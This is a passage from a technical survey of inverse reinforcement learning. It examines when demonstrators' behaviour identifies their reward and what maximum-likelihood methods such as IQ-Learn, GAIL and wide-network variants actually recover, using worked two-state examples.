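If training succeeds perfectly, the imitator behaves exactly like the demonstrator, and the best classifier assigns probability one half to every transition. That requires exp(f) = π(a|s), so f = log π(a|s). As Kang points out, an observer can get log π(a|s) by counting actions, so adversarial training adds no information about the reward. Any further information has to come from the assumed form of f.

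Suppose that transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. Then log π(a|s) also equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Write Δ for h − V and δ for g − r. Subtracting one expression from the other leaves

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0

for every possible move from s to s′. If the agent can reach two different states from the same s, Δ must be equal in both. Suppose that overlapping pairs of this kind link all the states together, and that every state can follow some other state or itself. Then Δ is the same number c everywhere, and δ is (1 − γ)c. So g is the true reward plus a constant. Fu, Luo and Levine's name for this linking condition is decomposability. The two-state example satisfies it, since the agent can reach both L and R from L, and the method would return the gap of 2.773.

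The condition fails if, for example, daytime states always lead to night-time states and vice versa. Adding 1 to the reward in every daytime state and subtracting 1/γ in every night-time state doesn't affect anything the agent can influence, because the changes cancel in pairs whatever it does. More generally, if the states fall into groups with no links between them, the method can add a different constant to h in each group.

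Random transitions cause two problems. The first is that the classifier can no longer match the data, because f depends on which next state occurs and log π(a|s) doesn't. If *switch* sometimes failed in the two-state example, f would have to take the same value whether the agent ended in L or in R, which requires h(L) = h(R). But then f couldn't distinguish the two actions. A later variant replaces h(s′) with its average under a learned model of the transitions, and Kang notes that this removes the mismatch except for errors in that model.

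The other problem would remain even with a perfect classifier. Suppose there are three states, L, M and R. In every state, one action leads to M and the other leads to L or R with equal probability. Raising the reward in L by 1 and lowering it in R by 1 has no effect on behaviour, because each action is as likely to lead to L as to R and the changes cancel on average. The reward is therefore not identifiable, even though all three states are linked.

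Cao and colleagues found that Fu, Luo and Levine had not made the role of actions in their condition precise, and that on some readings the condition was too weak. Cao and colleagues' version, which also covers random transitions, requires each state to offer as many actions as there are possible next states, with none of these actions' transition probabilities being a weighted combination of the others'. The example with L, M and R fails this requirement because it has three possible next states and only two actions. When the requirement holds, linking is necessary and sufficient.

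If the learned reward g may also depend on the action, none of this holds. Any function h then has a matching g that fits perfectly, so the observer again cannot narrow down the full family of equivalent rewards.

### The same reward in two settings

The observer can avoid restricting the form of the reward by watching it at work twice. Suppose two demonstrators have the same reward but different discount factors, or face different dynamics. Each record leaves its own shaping terms undetermined, and a mistake about the reward can survive only if it is a shaping term in both settings at once. Cao and colleagues call the pair value-distinguishing if, for functions w and w̃ of the state,

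w(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ p̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′) for all s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. The left side is a shaping term in the first setting and the right side is one in the second. If the pair is value-distinguishing, then either no reward fits both records or the reward is determined up to a constant.

In the two-state example, adding a second demonstrator with the same reward and γ = 0 identifies the reward up to a constant. This agent ignores the future, and since both actions earn the same in each state, it chooses each of them half the time. The observer therefore learns that the actions earn the same, which the state-only approach had to assume. The original demonstrator prefers R by odds of 4 to 1, and this preference must come entirely from the difference in future value. So 0.5 (V(R) − V(L)) = log 4, and the rest of the derivation continues as before.

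The weak point is the assumption that the two demonstrators have the same reward. The observer can sometimes detect that this is false. If the impatient agent stayed put 60% of the time in both states, the observer would need a soft-value gap of 3.58 to explain the choices in L and 1.96 to explain those in R, so no common reward would fit. But if it headed for L 60% of the time from both states, a common reward would fit perfectly with a gap of 3.58. The observer would then conclude that both agents enjoy heading for L, which is false of the original demonstrator.

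The two settings should also be quite different. Discount factors of 0.50 and 0.49 satisfy the condition in this example, but they make the equations almost redundant, so small errors in the estimated frequencies cause large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues suggest checking this sensitivity by comparing the system's largest singular value with its second smallest, since the smallest is always zero because constants are always a solution.

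### Testing several demonstrators by rank

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is awkward to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) reduce it to a matrix rank calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The matrix has one block of rows for each action a, made up of I − γ₁P_a and I − γ₂P̃_a side by side, where P_a and P̃_a contain the transition probabilities in the two settings. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, one less than its number of columns. For the two-state demonstrator and its impatient counterpart, the matrix has four columns and rank 3, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

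Most randomly chosen pairs seem to pass. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. But tiny errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank, so the paper also gives a stricter version of the test for estimated transitions, which requires a margin that grows with the size of the error.

When the two demonstrators share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, the rank condition reduces to the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single demonstrator. This is why both approaches worked in the two-state example and why both fail in the example with L, M and R, where no difference in discount factors could reveal how L compares with R.

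The test extends to any number of demonstrators, but Rolland and colleagues prove that no number is enough in the common situation where the state includes an exogenous variable. This is a part of the state that changes on its own, whatever the agent does, such as the weather or the stock market. A farmer who likes sunshine and an otherwise identical farmer who hates it would behave the same way, because even if their work depends on the weather, nothing they do affects how much sunshine there is. Watching more farmers in more climates doesn't help, since none of them can control the weather.

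Predicting behaviour may not require fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition, which holds exactly when every reward that fits the observed demonstrators also produces the correct policy in a given new environment. Their example is an agent moving on a 10-by-10 grid in a wind that pushes it off course. The reward is never fully identifiable because the wind's direction is exogenous. After four demonstrators with different wind patterns, more demonstrators gave no further information about the reward. A reward fitted to the four still produced the correct policy under a new wind pattern.

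### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can completely redesign the environment can put every state within the agent's control. Amin and Singh study this case for a perfect demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state.

Their procedure has two stages. In the first, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move permanently to the other. Each round eliminates half the states, so finding the best of d states takes about log₂ d rounds. A similar process finds the worst. In the second stage, the agent chooses, in each remaining state, between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds to find where the agent switches from one option to the other.

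If L, M and R had rewards of 0, 1 and 2.773, for example, the agent in M would accept the gamble once the chance of R exceeded 36%. M's reward is therefore 0.36 on a scale where L is 0 and R is 1. The experimenter can run these searches for all states at once, so the number of environments needed for an accuracy of ε grows only as log(d/ε). The searches recover the reward up to a choice of units.

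Few real experimenters have this much power. Amin and Singh also consider one who can only choose from a fixed list of environments, such as a psychologist who can add walls to a mouse's maze. They recommend picking, at each step, the environment guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards. They prove that, to rule out almost as much as the best possible strategy, this method needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments. In simulated mazes with rewards of up to 10, even the best result from a single maze had an average error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated square.

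### A demonstrator with a deadline

A single demonstrator with a deadline can show both patient and impatient behaviour. At its last decision it has no future to consider, so it chooses as if γ were 0. If its reward stays the same over time, comparing its last decision with earlier ones separates its immediate reward from the reward it expects later.

Suppose the two-state demonstrator starts in L, makes exactly two decisions, and earns nothing for the state it ends up in. At the second decision it chooses each action half the time in both states, so the two actions must earn the same. At the first it chooses R 80% of the time, so being in R at the second decision must be worth 2.773 more than being in L. Because no reward comes after the second decision's, this difference equals r(R) − r(L). An observer can therefore recover the difference from two decisions, provided that it sees them repeated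 many times.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) works out when behaviour identifies the reward in deterministic environments. Without discounting, a softmax demonstrator takes each possible path with probability proportional to exp(total reward/λ), so the path frequencies determine the total rewards up to a constant for each starting state. Splitting these totals into rewards for single steps requires paths that visit the states and actions in sufficiently different proportions.

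Whether a long horizon determines the reward depends on the environment's cycles. Kim and colleagues consider environments where the agent can get from any state and action to any other. They prove that a long enough horizon determines the reward up to a constant exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. An environment that alternates between day and night fails this condition because every cycle has an even length. A single action that leaves the agent where it is creates a cycle of length 1, so the condition holds. They therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's reward from its path through a maze to make sure the mouse can stand still.

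Random transitions can again prevent the reward from being identified. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability. An agent that earns 10 more in one state than in the others can't make reaching that state more likely, so it behaves just like an agent with a constant reward. Cao and colleagues give a condition that covers random transitions, but checking it takes time that grows exponentially with the horizon. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, found a test that takes only polynomial time. They applied it to a 5-by-5 grid where moves succeed 90% of the time and otherwise take the agent to a random neighbouring square or leave it in place. With a horizon of 15 steps, the reward was identifiable up to a constant, but not when they removed the chance of staying in place.

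A wrong assumption about the final state can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. Kim and colleagues assume that the final state is worth nothing, and Cao and colleagues assume that its worth is known. Suppose the two-state demonstrator also collects the usual 2.773 if it finishes in R. It then chooses R 80% of the time at every decision, including the last. An observer who believes that the final state is worthless will infer the log-policy reward, which fits the whole record perfectly, however long the horizon.

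### Known features

Applied work seldom treats the reward as an arbitrary table of numbers. It usually assumes a weighted sum of known features,

r(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + ⋯ + w_d f_d(s,a),

so that only the weights w₁, …, w_d are unknown. A driver's reward might be a weighted sum of speed, comfort and distance from other cars. Most shaping terms are not weighted sums of the chosen features, so the assumption excludes most of the equivalent rewards. Shehab and colleagues add that it can even remove the last unknown constant, if a constant reward isn't itself a weighted sum of the features.

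If the only feature in the two-state example is 1 in R and 0 in L, the observer finds a weight of 2.773 and recovers the true reward exactly.

Features can also make a reward identifiable when some variables are exogenous. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. The model has 400 states, so identifying an arbitrary reward from two demonstrators would require a matrix of rank 799, but the actual rank was 552. They then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment. The matrix for this restricted problem had full rank, 803, and they recovered the weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. Kalouptsidi and colleagues report something similar for economic predictions. Choices determine how behaviour would respond to a change in a market's volatility only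 if the reward is restricted, and the kinds of formula that most such studies use are restrictive enough, as long as the formula is right.

A good fit doesn't show that the formula is right. If the observer of the two-state demonstrator had used the feature "this action leads to R" instead of "the agent is in R", the weight would have been 1.386, the fit would have been equally perfect, and the observer would have recovered the log-policy reward plus a constant. A poor fit, however, can show that the features are inadequate. A later section discusses reward models that are too small.

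### The assumptions compared

The table assumes the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factors and, for softmax demonstrators, the temperature. The conditions in the middle column don't depend on the demonstrator's choices, so an observer can check them before collecting any demonstrations.

| Assumption | What it identifies | Can behaviour contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff of one action is known in every state | The exact reward | No. Some reward fits whatever payoffs the observer assumes |
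| The reward depends only on the state | The reward up to a constant, if the actions' effects vary enough | Sometimes. Some policies fit no state-only reward |
| Two demonstrators share a reward but differ in discount factor or dynamics | The reward up to a constant, if the pair is value-distinguishing | Sometimes. There may be no reward that fits both |
| A perfect demonstrator keeps the same state-only reward in environments the observer designs | The reward up to a choice of units, to any desired accuracy | Sometimes. The choices may fit only a constant reward |
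| The reward stays the same until a fixed deadline, and the worth of the final state is known | The reward up to a constant, if the horizon is long enough and the paths vary enough | Sometimes. Over longer horizons, some changing policies fit no fixed reward |
| The reward is a weighted sum of known features | The reward up to a constant or exactly, if few enough shaping terms fit the features | Sometimes. The policy may fit no weighted sum |

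## What maximising the likelihood determines

The second of the five premises is that the true reward maximises the likelihood. It holds if the demonstrator follows the softmax rule and the observer knows its temperature, discount factor and environment. In each state, the average log-probability of the observed actions is highest when the model's probabilities equal the demonstrator's, and the true reward makes them equal, as does every equivalent reward. Unless the observer adds an assumption like those in the previous section, the likelihood therefore has many maximisers, and which one training returns depends on something other than the demonstrator's behaviour.

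### The objective

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, use the discounted log-likelihood

J(r) = E[log π_r(a₀|s₀) + γ log π_r(a₁|s₁) + γ² log π_r(a₂|s₂) + ⋯],

where π_r is the softmax policy for the reward r and the average is over the demonstrator's trajectories. An ordinary likelihood gives every decision the same weight, whereas this one gives earlier decisions more. The difference doesn't affect which rewards come out best, since a reward that reproduces the demonstrator's policy is best in every state at once.

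Discounting makes the objective much simpler. By the softmax formula and the soft Bellman equation, each log-probability is

λ log π_r(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V_r(s′) − V_r(s), summing over next states s′.

When we add these up along a trajectory, each step contributes the discounted soft value of the next state, and the following step subtracts it again. On average, only the soft value of the starting state survives:

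λJ(r) = E[r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + ⋯] − E[V_r(s₀)].

The first term is the demonstrator's total reward under r. The second is the highest total any agent could achieve under r, including the entropy bonus. Maximising the likelihood therefore means finding a reward function that minimises the gap between them.

Suppose the two-state demonstrator starts in L. Under the true reward, it earns 2.218 on average and V(L) is 3.219, so J is 2.218 − 3.219 = −1.001. Under the log-policy reward, it earns −1.001 on average and V(L) is zero, so J is again −1.001. Under the swapped-value reward, J is 4.990 − 5.991, which is also −1.001. A reward of zero everywhere gives a lower J, −1.386.

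### Its gradient

To see how training changes a reward, suppose we raise r(s,a) slightly for one state and action. The first term of the objective rises in proportion to the demonstrator's occupancy ρ_D(s,a), the discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. The second term rises in proportion to the model's occupancy ρ_r(s,a). (The model's policy also shifts a little, but it was already the best policy for r, so a small shift has almost no effect on its total.) So

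λ ∂J/∂r(s,a) = ρ_D(s,a) − ρ_r(s,a).

Gradient ascent raises the reward for whatever the demonstrator does more often than the model does, and lowers it for whatever the model does more often. Zeng and colleagues estimate the gradient by sampling one trajectory from the demonstrator and one from the model's current policy.

The table shows the first step for the two-state demonstrator when it starts in L and every reward starts at zero. The model then chooses each action half the time.

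| State and action | Demonstrator's occupancy | Model's occupancy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0.24 | 0.75 | −0.51 |
| L, switch to R | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| R, stay | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| R, switch to L | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |

The true reward is the same for both actions in R, yet the first step already raises one and lowers the other.

### Concavity

The objective is concave in r, so every local maximum is a global maximum. It is the demonstrator's total reward, which is linear in r, minus V_r(s₀), which is a maximum over policies. For any fixed policy, the total of rewards and bonuses is a linear function of r plus a constant. A maximum of such functions is convex, and subtracting a convex function from a linear one gives a concave function.

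This argument applies when the reward is linear in its parameters, as in a table or a weighted sum of features, but not when it is a neural network. It also requires an exact average over next states. In a finite record from an environment with random transitions, the demonstrator sometimes lands in a better state than expected, and the terms in V no longer cancel completely. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the leftover terms can make the log-likelihood non-concave. In their counterexample, the agent makes two decisions, and one of its first actions leads to either of two states with equal probability. Given a single recorded trajectory, two candidate rewards have log-likelihoods of −1.29 and −1.48, but the reward halfway between them has −1.64, which is lower than both and therefore impossible for a concave function.

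An observer who knows the transition probabilities can avoid the problem by maximising the total recorded reward minus the exact soft value. This objective is still concave. With unlimited data it is equivalent to the likelihood, and in a deterministic environment the two agree on any record.

### Matching the demonstrator's frequencies

At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the model's occupancies equal the demonstrator's. The policies then match too, because dividing an action's occupancy in a state by the state's total occupancy gives the probability of taking that action there. With unlimited data and an unrestricted reward, maximising the likelihood therefore reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly in every state the demonstrator visits.

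Ziebart and colleagues reached much the same method from a different direction in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They started with features of the demonstrator's behaviour, such as how much time a driver spends on motorways. Many policies produce the same feature totals, so they chose the most random one, which adds no assumptions beyond the totals. Zeng and colleagues prove that for discounted problems this is equivalent to maximising the likelihood, if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The weights are the Lagrange multipliers for the constraints that the policy match the demonstrator's totals, and they measure how much entropy is lost to meet each constraint.

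For example, the two-state demonstrator starting in L has a discounted total of 0.8 steps in R. An agent that always leaves L but also leaves R half the time has the same total. The most random policy with that total chooses R 80% of the time, and the multiplier is 2.773, which equals the true reward in R. If the demonstrator had been the other agent, the method would have returned the same 2.773 and the wrong policy, because it matches only the features it is given.

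Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, consider the case with a separate requirement for each state-action pair. The multipliers then form the whole table of rewards, though Ho and Ermon use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

This also explains why the table isn't unique. Under any policy, each state's total occupancy equals its probability of being the starting state plus γ times the flow into it. In the two-state example, these two equations mean that once the two occupancies in L match the demonstrator's, the two in R must match as well. So two of the four matching requirements are redundant, and the multipliers have two degrees of freedom left.

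### Flat directions

Those degrees of freedom are the potential-shaping terms. They don't affect the policy, so J doesn't depend on them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a converse for problems that have a fixed number of steps and whose rewards are weighted sums of features. They show that the objective has zero curvature only along directions that amount to potential shaping, apart from changes to rewards for things that never happen. These directions are the same at every reward.

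More data improves the reward estimate only in directions where the likelihood curves. Changing the reward along a shaping direction does not change the likelihood of any record of behaviour, however long.

### Where training from zero ends

Gradient ascent from a particular starting point still ends at a particular reward. The objective is constant along every shaping direction, so each gradient step is perpendicular to all of them. This also follows from the occupancies. A shaping term adds the same amount to every policy's expected total, so the occupancy differences, weighted by that term, sum to zero.

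In the two-state example, this means that training never changes either of these quantities:

0.5 r(L,stay) + r(L,switch) − 0.5 r(R,switch),

0.5 r(R,stay) + r(R,switch) − 0.5 r(L,switch).

For the true reward, the two quantities are −1.386 and 4.159. If every reward starts at zero, both quantities start at zero and stay there throughout, so training can't reach the true reward even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

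We can calculate where it does arrive. The final reward must reproduce the demonstrator's policy, so it has the form λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′), with two unknown soft values. Setting both quantities to zero gives

1.5 v(L) − v(R) = 0.223 and 1.5 v(R) − v(L) = 1.609,

so v(L) = 1.555 and v(R) = 2.110. The resulting rewards are −0.832 for staying in L, 0.277 for switching to R, 0.832 for staying in R and −0.277 for switching to L. Because the objective is concave and has a finite maximum, gradient ascent with small enough steps converges to these numbers.

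The fitted model chooses R exactly 80% of the time from both states, but its reward is wrong. Its reward for being in R is only 0.555 higher than for being in L, while the true difference is 2.773. If the two actions swapped effects, the model would predict that the demonstrator ends in R 30% of the time, but the demonstrator would still end there 80% of the time.

In general, exact gradient ascent on a table of rewards ends at the equivalent reward nearest its starting point in Euclidean distance. The data determine the component of the reward perpendicular to the shaping directions, and the starting point determines the rest. Starting at zero is sensible, but the resulting preference for small rewards is not evidence about the demonstrator.

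The result also depends on which parameters the observer trains. Suppose we train a table of soft action values Q instead of rewards, starting from zero and maximising the same likelihood. Adding a constant to every Q in a state does not change the policy, so the two values in each state always sum to zero, and training ends at ±0.693. Converting these values back into rewards gives the log-policy reward plus a constant. Popular optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, generally end at a different point because their steps are not perpendicular to the shaping directions. With one parameter per state, training from zero ends at −1.386 in L and 1.386 in R, which gives the true gap, but only because the observer has assumed a state-only reward. For neural networks, the end point also depends on the architecture.

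### Demonstrators who never make mistakes

Unlike in the cases so far, the objective has no finite maximum if the demonstrator always takes the same action in some state. A softmax policy with finite rewards gives every action a positive probability, so it is always possible to raise the likelihood by making the observed action more probable.

Suppose the two-state demonstrator goes to R every time, and we fit a state-only reward with gap g = r(R) − r(L). The model chooses R with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g/2)).

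| Gap g | Probability of R | J |
|---|---|---|
| 2.773 | 80% | −0.446 |
| 10 | 99.3% | −0.013 |
| 20 | 99.995% | −0.0001 |

J approaches zero but never reaches it. The gradient shrinks as fast as the remaining probability of a mistake, so the gap grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of training steps. The gap the observer reports therefore depends on when training stopped.

A genuine softmax demonstrator can cause the same trouble in a short record. If the record includes only ten visits to L, there is about an 11% chance that the demonstrator switched every time. Ho and Ermon note that in large environments most states and actions never appear in a finite record, so an imitator that matched the recorded occupancies exactly could never visit them. They add a penalty on the cost function, called a regulariser, so that the imitator's occupancies only have to be close to the demonstrator's.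 They show that the choice of penalty determines how that closeness is measured.

### Letting a penalty choose the reward

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) combines such a penalty with a table or network of soft action values, Q. Standard methods alternate between changing the reward and finding the best policy for it. IQ-Learn instead trains only Q, which gives both the softmax policy and the reward r_Q, equal to Q minus the discounted soft value of the next state.

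With λ = 1 and one common choice of penalty, IQ-Learn maximises the same objective as before, the demonstrator's return under r_Q minus the soft value of the starting state, but with r_Q²/(4α) subtracted at each step of the demonstrator's trajectory. A larger α weakens the penalty.

Garg and colleagues prove that the IQ-Learn problem has exactly one solution with a suitable penalty, but this doesn't prove that IQ-Learn identifies the reward. Kang shows that without the penalty, the objective is the log-likelihood and doesn't change under shaping. The penalty makes the solution unique by selecting one of the equivalent rewards, and it would select the same one whichever of them the demonstrator had.

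The penalty also affects the fit. For α = 1, Garg and colleagues' formula for the best reward is 2(1 − ρ/ρ_D), where ρ is the imitator's occupancy. If the imitator matched the demonstrator perfectly, this reward would be zero everywhere, and the imitator, as a softmax agent, would choose at random. So the match can't be perfect unless the demonstrator also chooses at random. We solved the two-state example numerically for a demonstrator who starts in L and found that the imitator chooses R about 73% of the time instead of 80%.

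As the penalty weakens, the policy approaches the demonstrator's, and the reward approaches the equivalent reward with the smallest average square along the demonstrator's trajectory. That average depends on which states the demonstrator visits most, and therefore on where it starts. The table compares this limit with the other methods' results. All the rewards listed produce the same 80% and 20%.

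| Source of the reward | L, stay | L, switch | R, stay | R, switch | V(R) − V(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 2.773 | 2.773 | 2.773 |
| Gradient ascent on rewards from zero | −0.832 | 0.277 | 0.832 | −0.277 | 0.555 |
| Gradient ascent on Q from zero | −1.151 | 0.235 | 0.235 | −1.151 | 0 |
| IQ-Learn, very weak penalty, start in L | −1.109 | 0.079 | 0.475 | −0.713 | 0.396 |
| IQ-Learn, very weak penalty, start in R | −1.536 | −0.576 | 0.277 | −0.682 | 0.853 |

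The demonstrator has the same preferences in the last two rows, but it appears to like R more than twice as strongly when its trajectories begin there.

IQ-Learn nevertheless imitates very well. From a single demonstration, it learned to control a simulated humanoid with a score of 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313. Garg and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the learned and true rewards on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but the penalty can't guarantee this in other environments. Across the four entries of the two-state example, the correlation is only 0.32 when the demonstrator starts in L. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to transfer, and Zeng and colleagues criticise the method for the same reason.

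### Generative adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon argued that if the goal is to imitate a demonstrator, learning a reward first is indirect and takes a lot of unnecessary computation. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains an imitator against a classifier, as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning does, but the classifier contains no reward term. It estimates the probability D(s,a) that a state and action came from the demonstrator, and the imitator learns from this estimate.

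It is tempting to use the trained classifier as a reward function. But as econirl's *IRL Identification Boundaries* explains, the best classifier satisfies

log(D(s,a)/(1 − D(s,a))) = log(ρ_D(s,a)/ρ(s,a)),

which is a density ratio and not a reward. It measures how much more often the demonstrator does something than the current imitator does. In the two-state example with a start in L, an imitator that chooses at random produces log-ratios of −1.139 and 0.247 for staying and switching in L, and 0.940 and −0.446 for staying and switching in R. As the imitator improves, all four shrink towards zero. With perfect imitation the classifier assigns probability one half to everything, and an agent trained on that signal alone would have no reason to prefer R.

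GAIL's full objective also includes an entropy bonus for the imitator. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes this objective as the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the two occupancies, minus λ times the policy's entropy. The bonus prevents a perfect match for the same reason as the penalty in IQ-Learn, so some differences remain in the ratios. A function of those ratios is then a reward that produces the imitator's policy, but the penalty again determines which of the equivalent rewards it is.

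An observer also cannot recover the true reward by fitting a Q to the imitator afterwards and rearranging the soft Bellman equation. Kang points out that matching occupancies constrains only averages of the errors in that equation, weighted by how often the agent visits each state and action. A candidate Q can have a positive error in L and a negative one in R that cancel exactly, and the imitator's behaviour would not reveal either error.

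## When gradient training reaches the maximum

The third of the five premises is that gradient training reaches the maximum of the likelihood. This holds for a table of rewards, because the likelihood is concave. In larger problems, the reward is often a neural network, so the likelihood is no longer concave in the parameters we train. Each gradient also requires the best policy for the current reward, which takes a lot of computation to find. Several theorems cover training under these conditions, but they don't all prove the same thing.

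### Four things a theorem can prove

A convergence theorem may show that training leads to any of the following:

- a stationary point, where the gradient of the likelihood is zero
- a global maximum of the likelihood
- the demonstrator's policy
- the true reward

None of these guarantees the next. Suppose we fit the two-state demonstrator with r(L) = 0 and r(R) = max(0, θ), and θ starts at −1. A small change in θ doesn't change the reward, so the gradient is zero and training never changes θ. The model keeps choosing each action half the time. If the demonstrator starts in L, the discounted log-likelihood J stays at −1.386, although θ = 2.773 would raise it to −1.001.

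A global maximum of the likelihood can still give the wrong policy if the record of behaviour is short, because a flexible model reproduces the recorded action frequencies rather than the demonstrator's actual probabilities. Training can also recover the right policy but the wrong reward, as happens when gradient ascent on a table of rewards starts from zero.

### Alternating between policy and reward

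Early maximum-entropy methods solved the whole reinforcement learning problem again after every change to the reward. Zeng and colleagues' 2022 algorithm does only a little of that work each time. Every round has two steps:

1. Calculate the soft action values of the current policy under the current reward, and make the softmax of those values the new policy.
2. Move the reward parameters one step along the gradient, estimating it from one demonstrator trajectory and one from the new policy.

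If the reward stayed fixed, repeated policy steps would converge to the best policy for that reward at a geometric rate. The reward changes, but if the reward steps are small enough, the policy can stay close to the best one for the current reward.

Zeng and colleagues prove that over K rounds, with reward steps of order K⁻¹ᐟ², the average squared gradient of the likelihood and the average gap between the current policy and the best one for the current reward both shrink like K⁻¹ᐟ². This establishes only a stationary point, which need not be a maximum. Because the bound is on an average, it shows that some rounds have a small gradient, but not that the last one does. The proof assumes that the agent's long-run behaviour settles down quickly under every policy, that the reward varies smoothly with its parameters, and that the soft action values in the first step are accurate. Zhang, Zeng and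 colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, point out that the last assumption is unrealistic in large problems. The theorem doesn't cover the practical version of the algorithm, which approximates these values with several steps of a standard reinforcement learning method.

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the likelihood is concave, so the stationary point is also a global maximum and the maximum-entropy solution. This solution is guaranteed to be the true reward only if the features rule out the other equivalent rewards.

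We can follow this in the two-state example, with a single feature that is 1 in R and 0 in L. Here, one policy step gives exactly the best policy for the current reward, because both states offer the same destinations. If the demonstrator starts in L and we use exact averages, the gradient is 0.8 minus the model's probability of choosing R. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, the reward for R is 1.80 after ten steps and 2.39 after twenty. Near the solution, each step removes about 8% of the remaining error, and the reward converges to its true value of 2.773.

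This algorithm has to run its current policy in the environment, which may be impossible with, say, a hospital's treatment records. Zeng and colleagues later developed an offline version that first learns a model of the transitions from the record and then trains inside that model. It also penalises values in regions that the record doesn't cover, so that the policy can't exploit the model's mistakes there. Kang considers this version close to a two-step method that Hotz and Miller introduced to econometrics in 1993, which also estimates the transitions before the reward. Both methods need a lot of data to learn the transitions when the state has many dimensions, and any errors in the transitions carry over into the reward.

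### Very wide networks

Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to rewards represented by a neural network. The network has one hidden layer of m units,

r̂(x) = (1/m) Σ bⱼ max(0, θⱼ·x), summing over units j,

where x is a vector of length 1 that describes the state and action. Each bⱼ is randomly set to 1 or −1 and then stays fixed, so training changes only the weights θⱼ. A second network of the same form represents the soft action values, Q.

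Their main algorithm updates both networks in every round. It observes one transition under the current policy and adjusts the Q network once to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. If the Q weights have moved further than a fixed distance B from their starting values, it pulls them back. The new policy is the softmax of the Q network with its weights averaged over the rounds so far. The algorithm then takes one reward step like that of Zeng and colleagues. Q and the reward have separate step sizes, chosen so that Q can keep up with the changing reward.

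Zhang and colleagues state that after K rounds the average squared gradient is of order K⁻¹ᐟ⁸, plus an error that shrinks as the network gets wider. Reaching an accuracy of ε therefore takes about ε⁻⁸ rounds, which for ε = 0.1 is a hundred million, before any constants. They also analyse a nested version that updates Q k + 2 times in round k. It needs only about ε⁻⁴ rounds, but those rounds contain about ε⁻⁸ updates of Q, so by these bounds the single-loop version doesn't save any updates.

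The proof of the single-loop rate has a gap. It bounds the drop in the squared distance to a target by the squared length of the step. This bound fails when a point moves straight towards its target from a distance of 2 to a distance of 1, because the squared distance falls by 3 while the squared length of the step is 1. The proof for the nested version doesn't use this bound.

### Why width helps

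Training gets stuck when the reward has only one unit and that unit has switched off, as in the example with max(0, θ). In a wide random layer, about half the units are active for any given input, so some weights always affect the reward. Width also makes the reward nearly linear in the weights, because a unit's output is linear in its weights except where the unit switches on or off, and each unit has to change less when there are more of them.

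Dividing the sum by √m, as most of the theory does, makes the effect easiest to see. Suppose the inputs have four dimensions and we want to raise the output at one input by 1. With 100 units, each active unit has to shift by about 0.2, and about 8% of all units switch off. With 10,000 units, the shift is 0.02 and fewer than 1% switch off. So the reward can change substantially while the network stays close to its linear approximation. For a linear reward the likelihood is concave, so for a very wide network it should be nearly concave, and a stationary point should be close to a global maximum.

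Zhang and colleagues make this argument for a fixed policy. They show that the demonstrator's total reward minus the model's total, including its entropy bonus, is concave in the weights up to an error of order m⁻¹ᐟ². They conclude that a stationary reward and its best policy form a saddle point, where changing either one alone cannot improve its side of the objective, and that the reward then globally maximizes the likelihood.

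The bounds, however, come from dividing by m rather than √m, which weakens the conclusion. The gradient of the likelihood then has length at most 2/(√m(1 − γ)), whatever the weights are. For γ = 0.5 and m = 10,000 units, that is 0.04, so the gradient is already small before training begins. To produce a reward as large as 2.773, the average unit would have to move by nearly three times its initial length, which is too far for the linear approximation to hold. Dividing by √m would avoid both problems, but the bounds would have to be derived again.

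### What a small likelihood gap leaves open

Zhang and colleagues write that their algorithm can recover the true reward. The result they offer for this is a corollary. It assumes that the true reward of an action is known and that the parameters lie in a bounded set, and concludes that with enough demonstrations

J(true reward) − J(fitted reward) ≤ ε

with high probability. This bounds a gap in likelihood, not the distance between the two rewards.

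If the true reward reproduces the demonstrator's policy, the likelihood gap equals the discounted sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the model's. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only if they are the same.) A small gap therefore means that the model behaves much like the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator visits.

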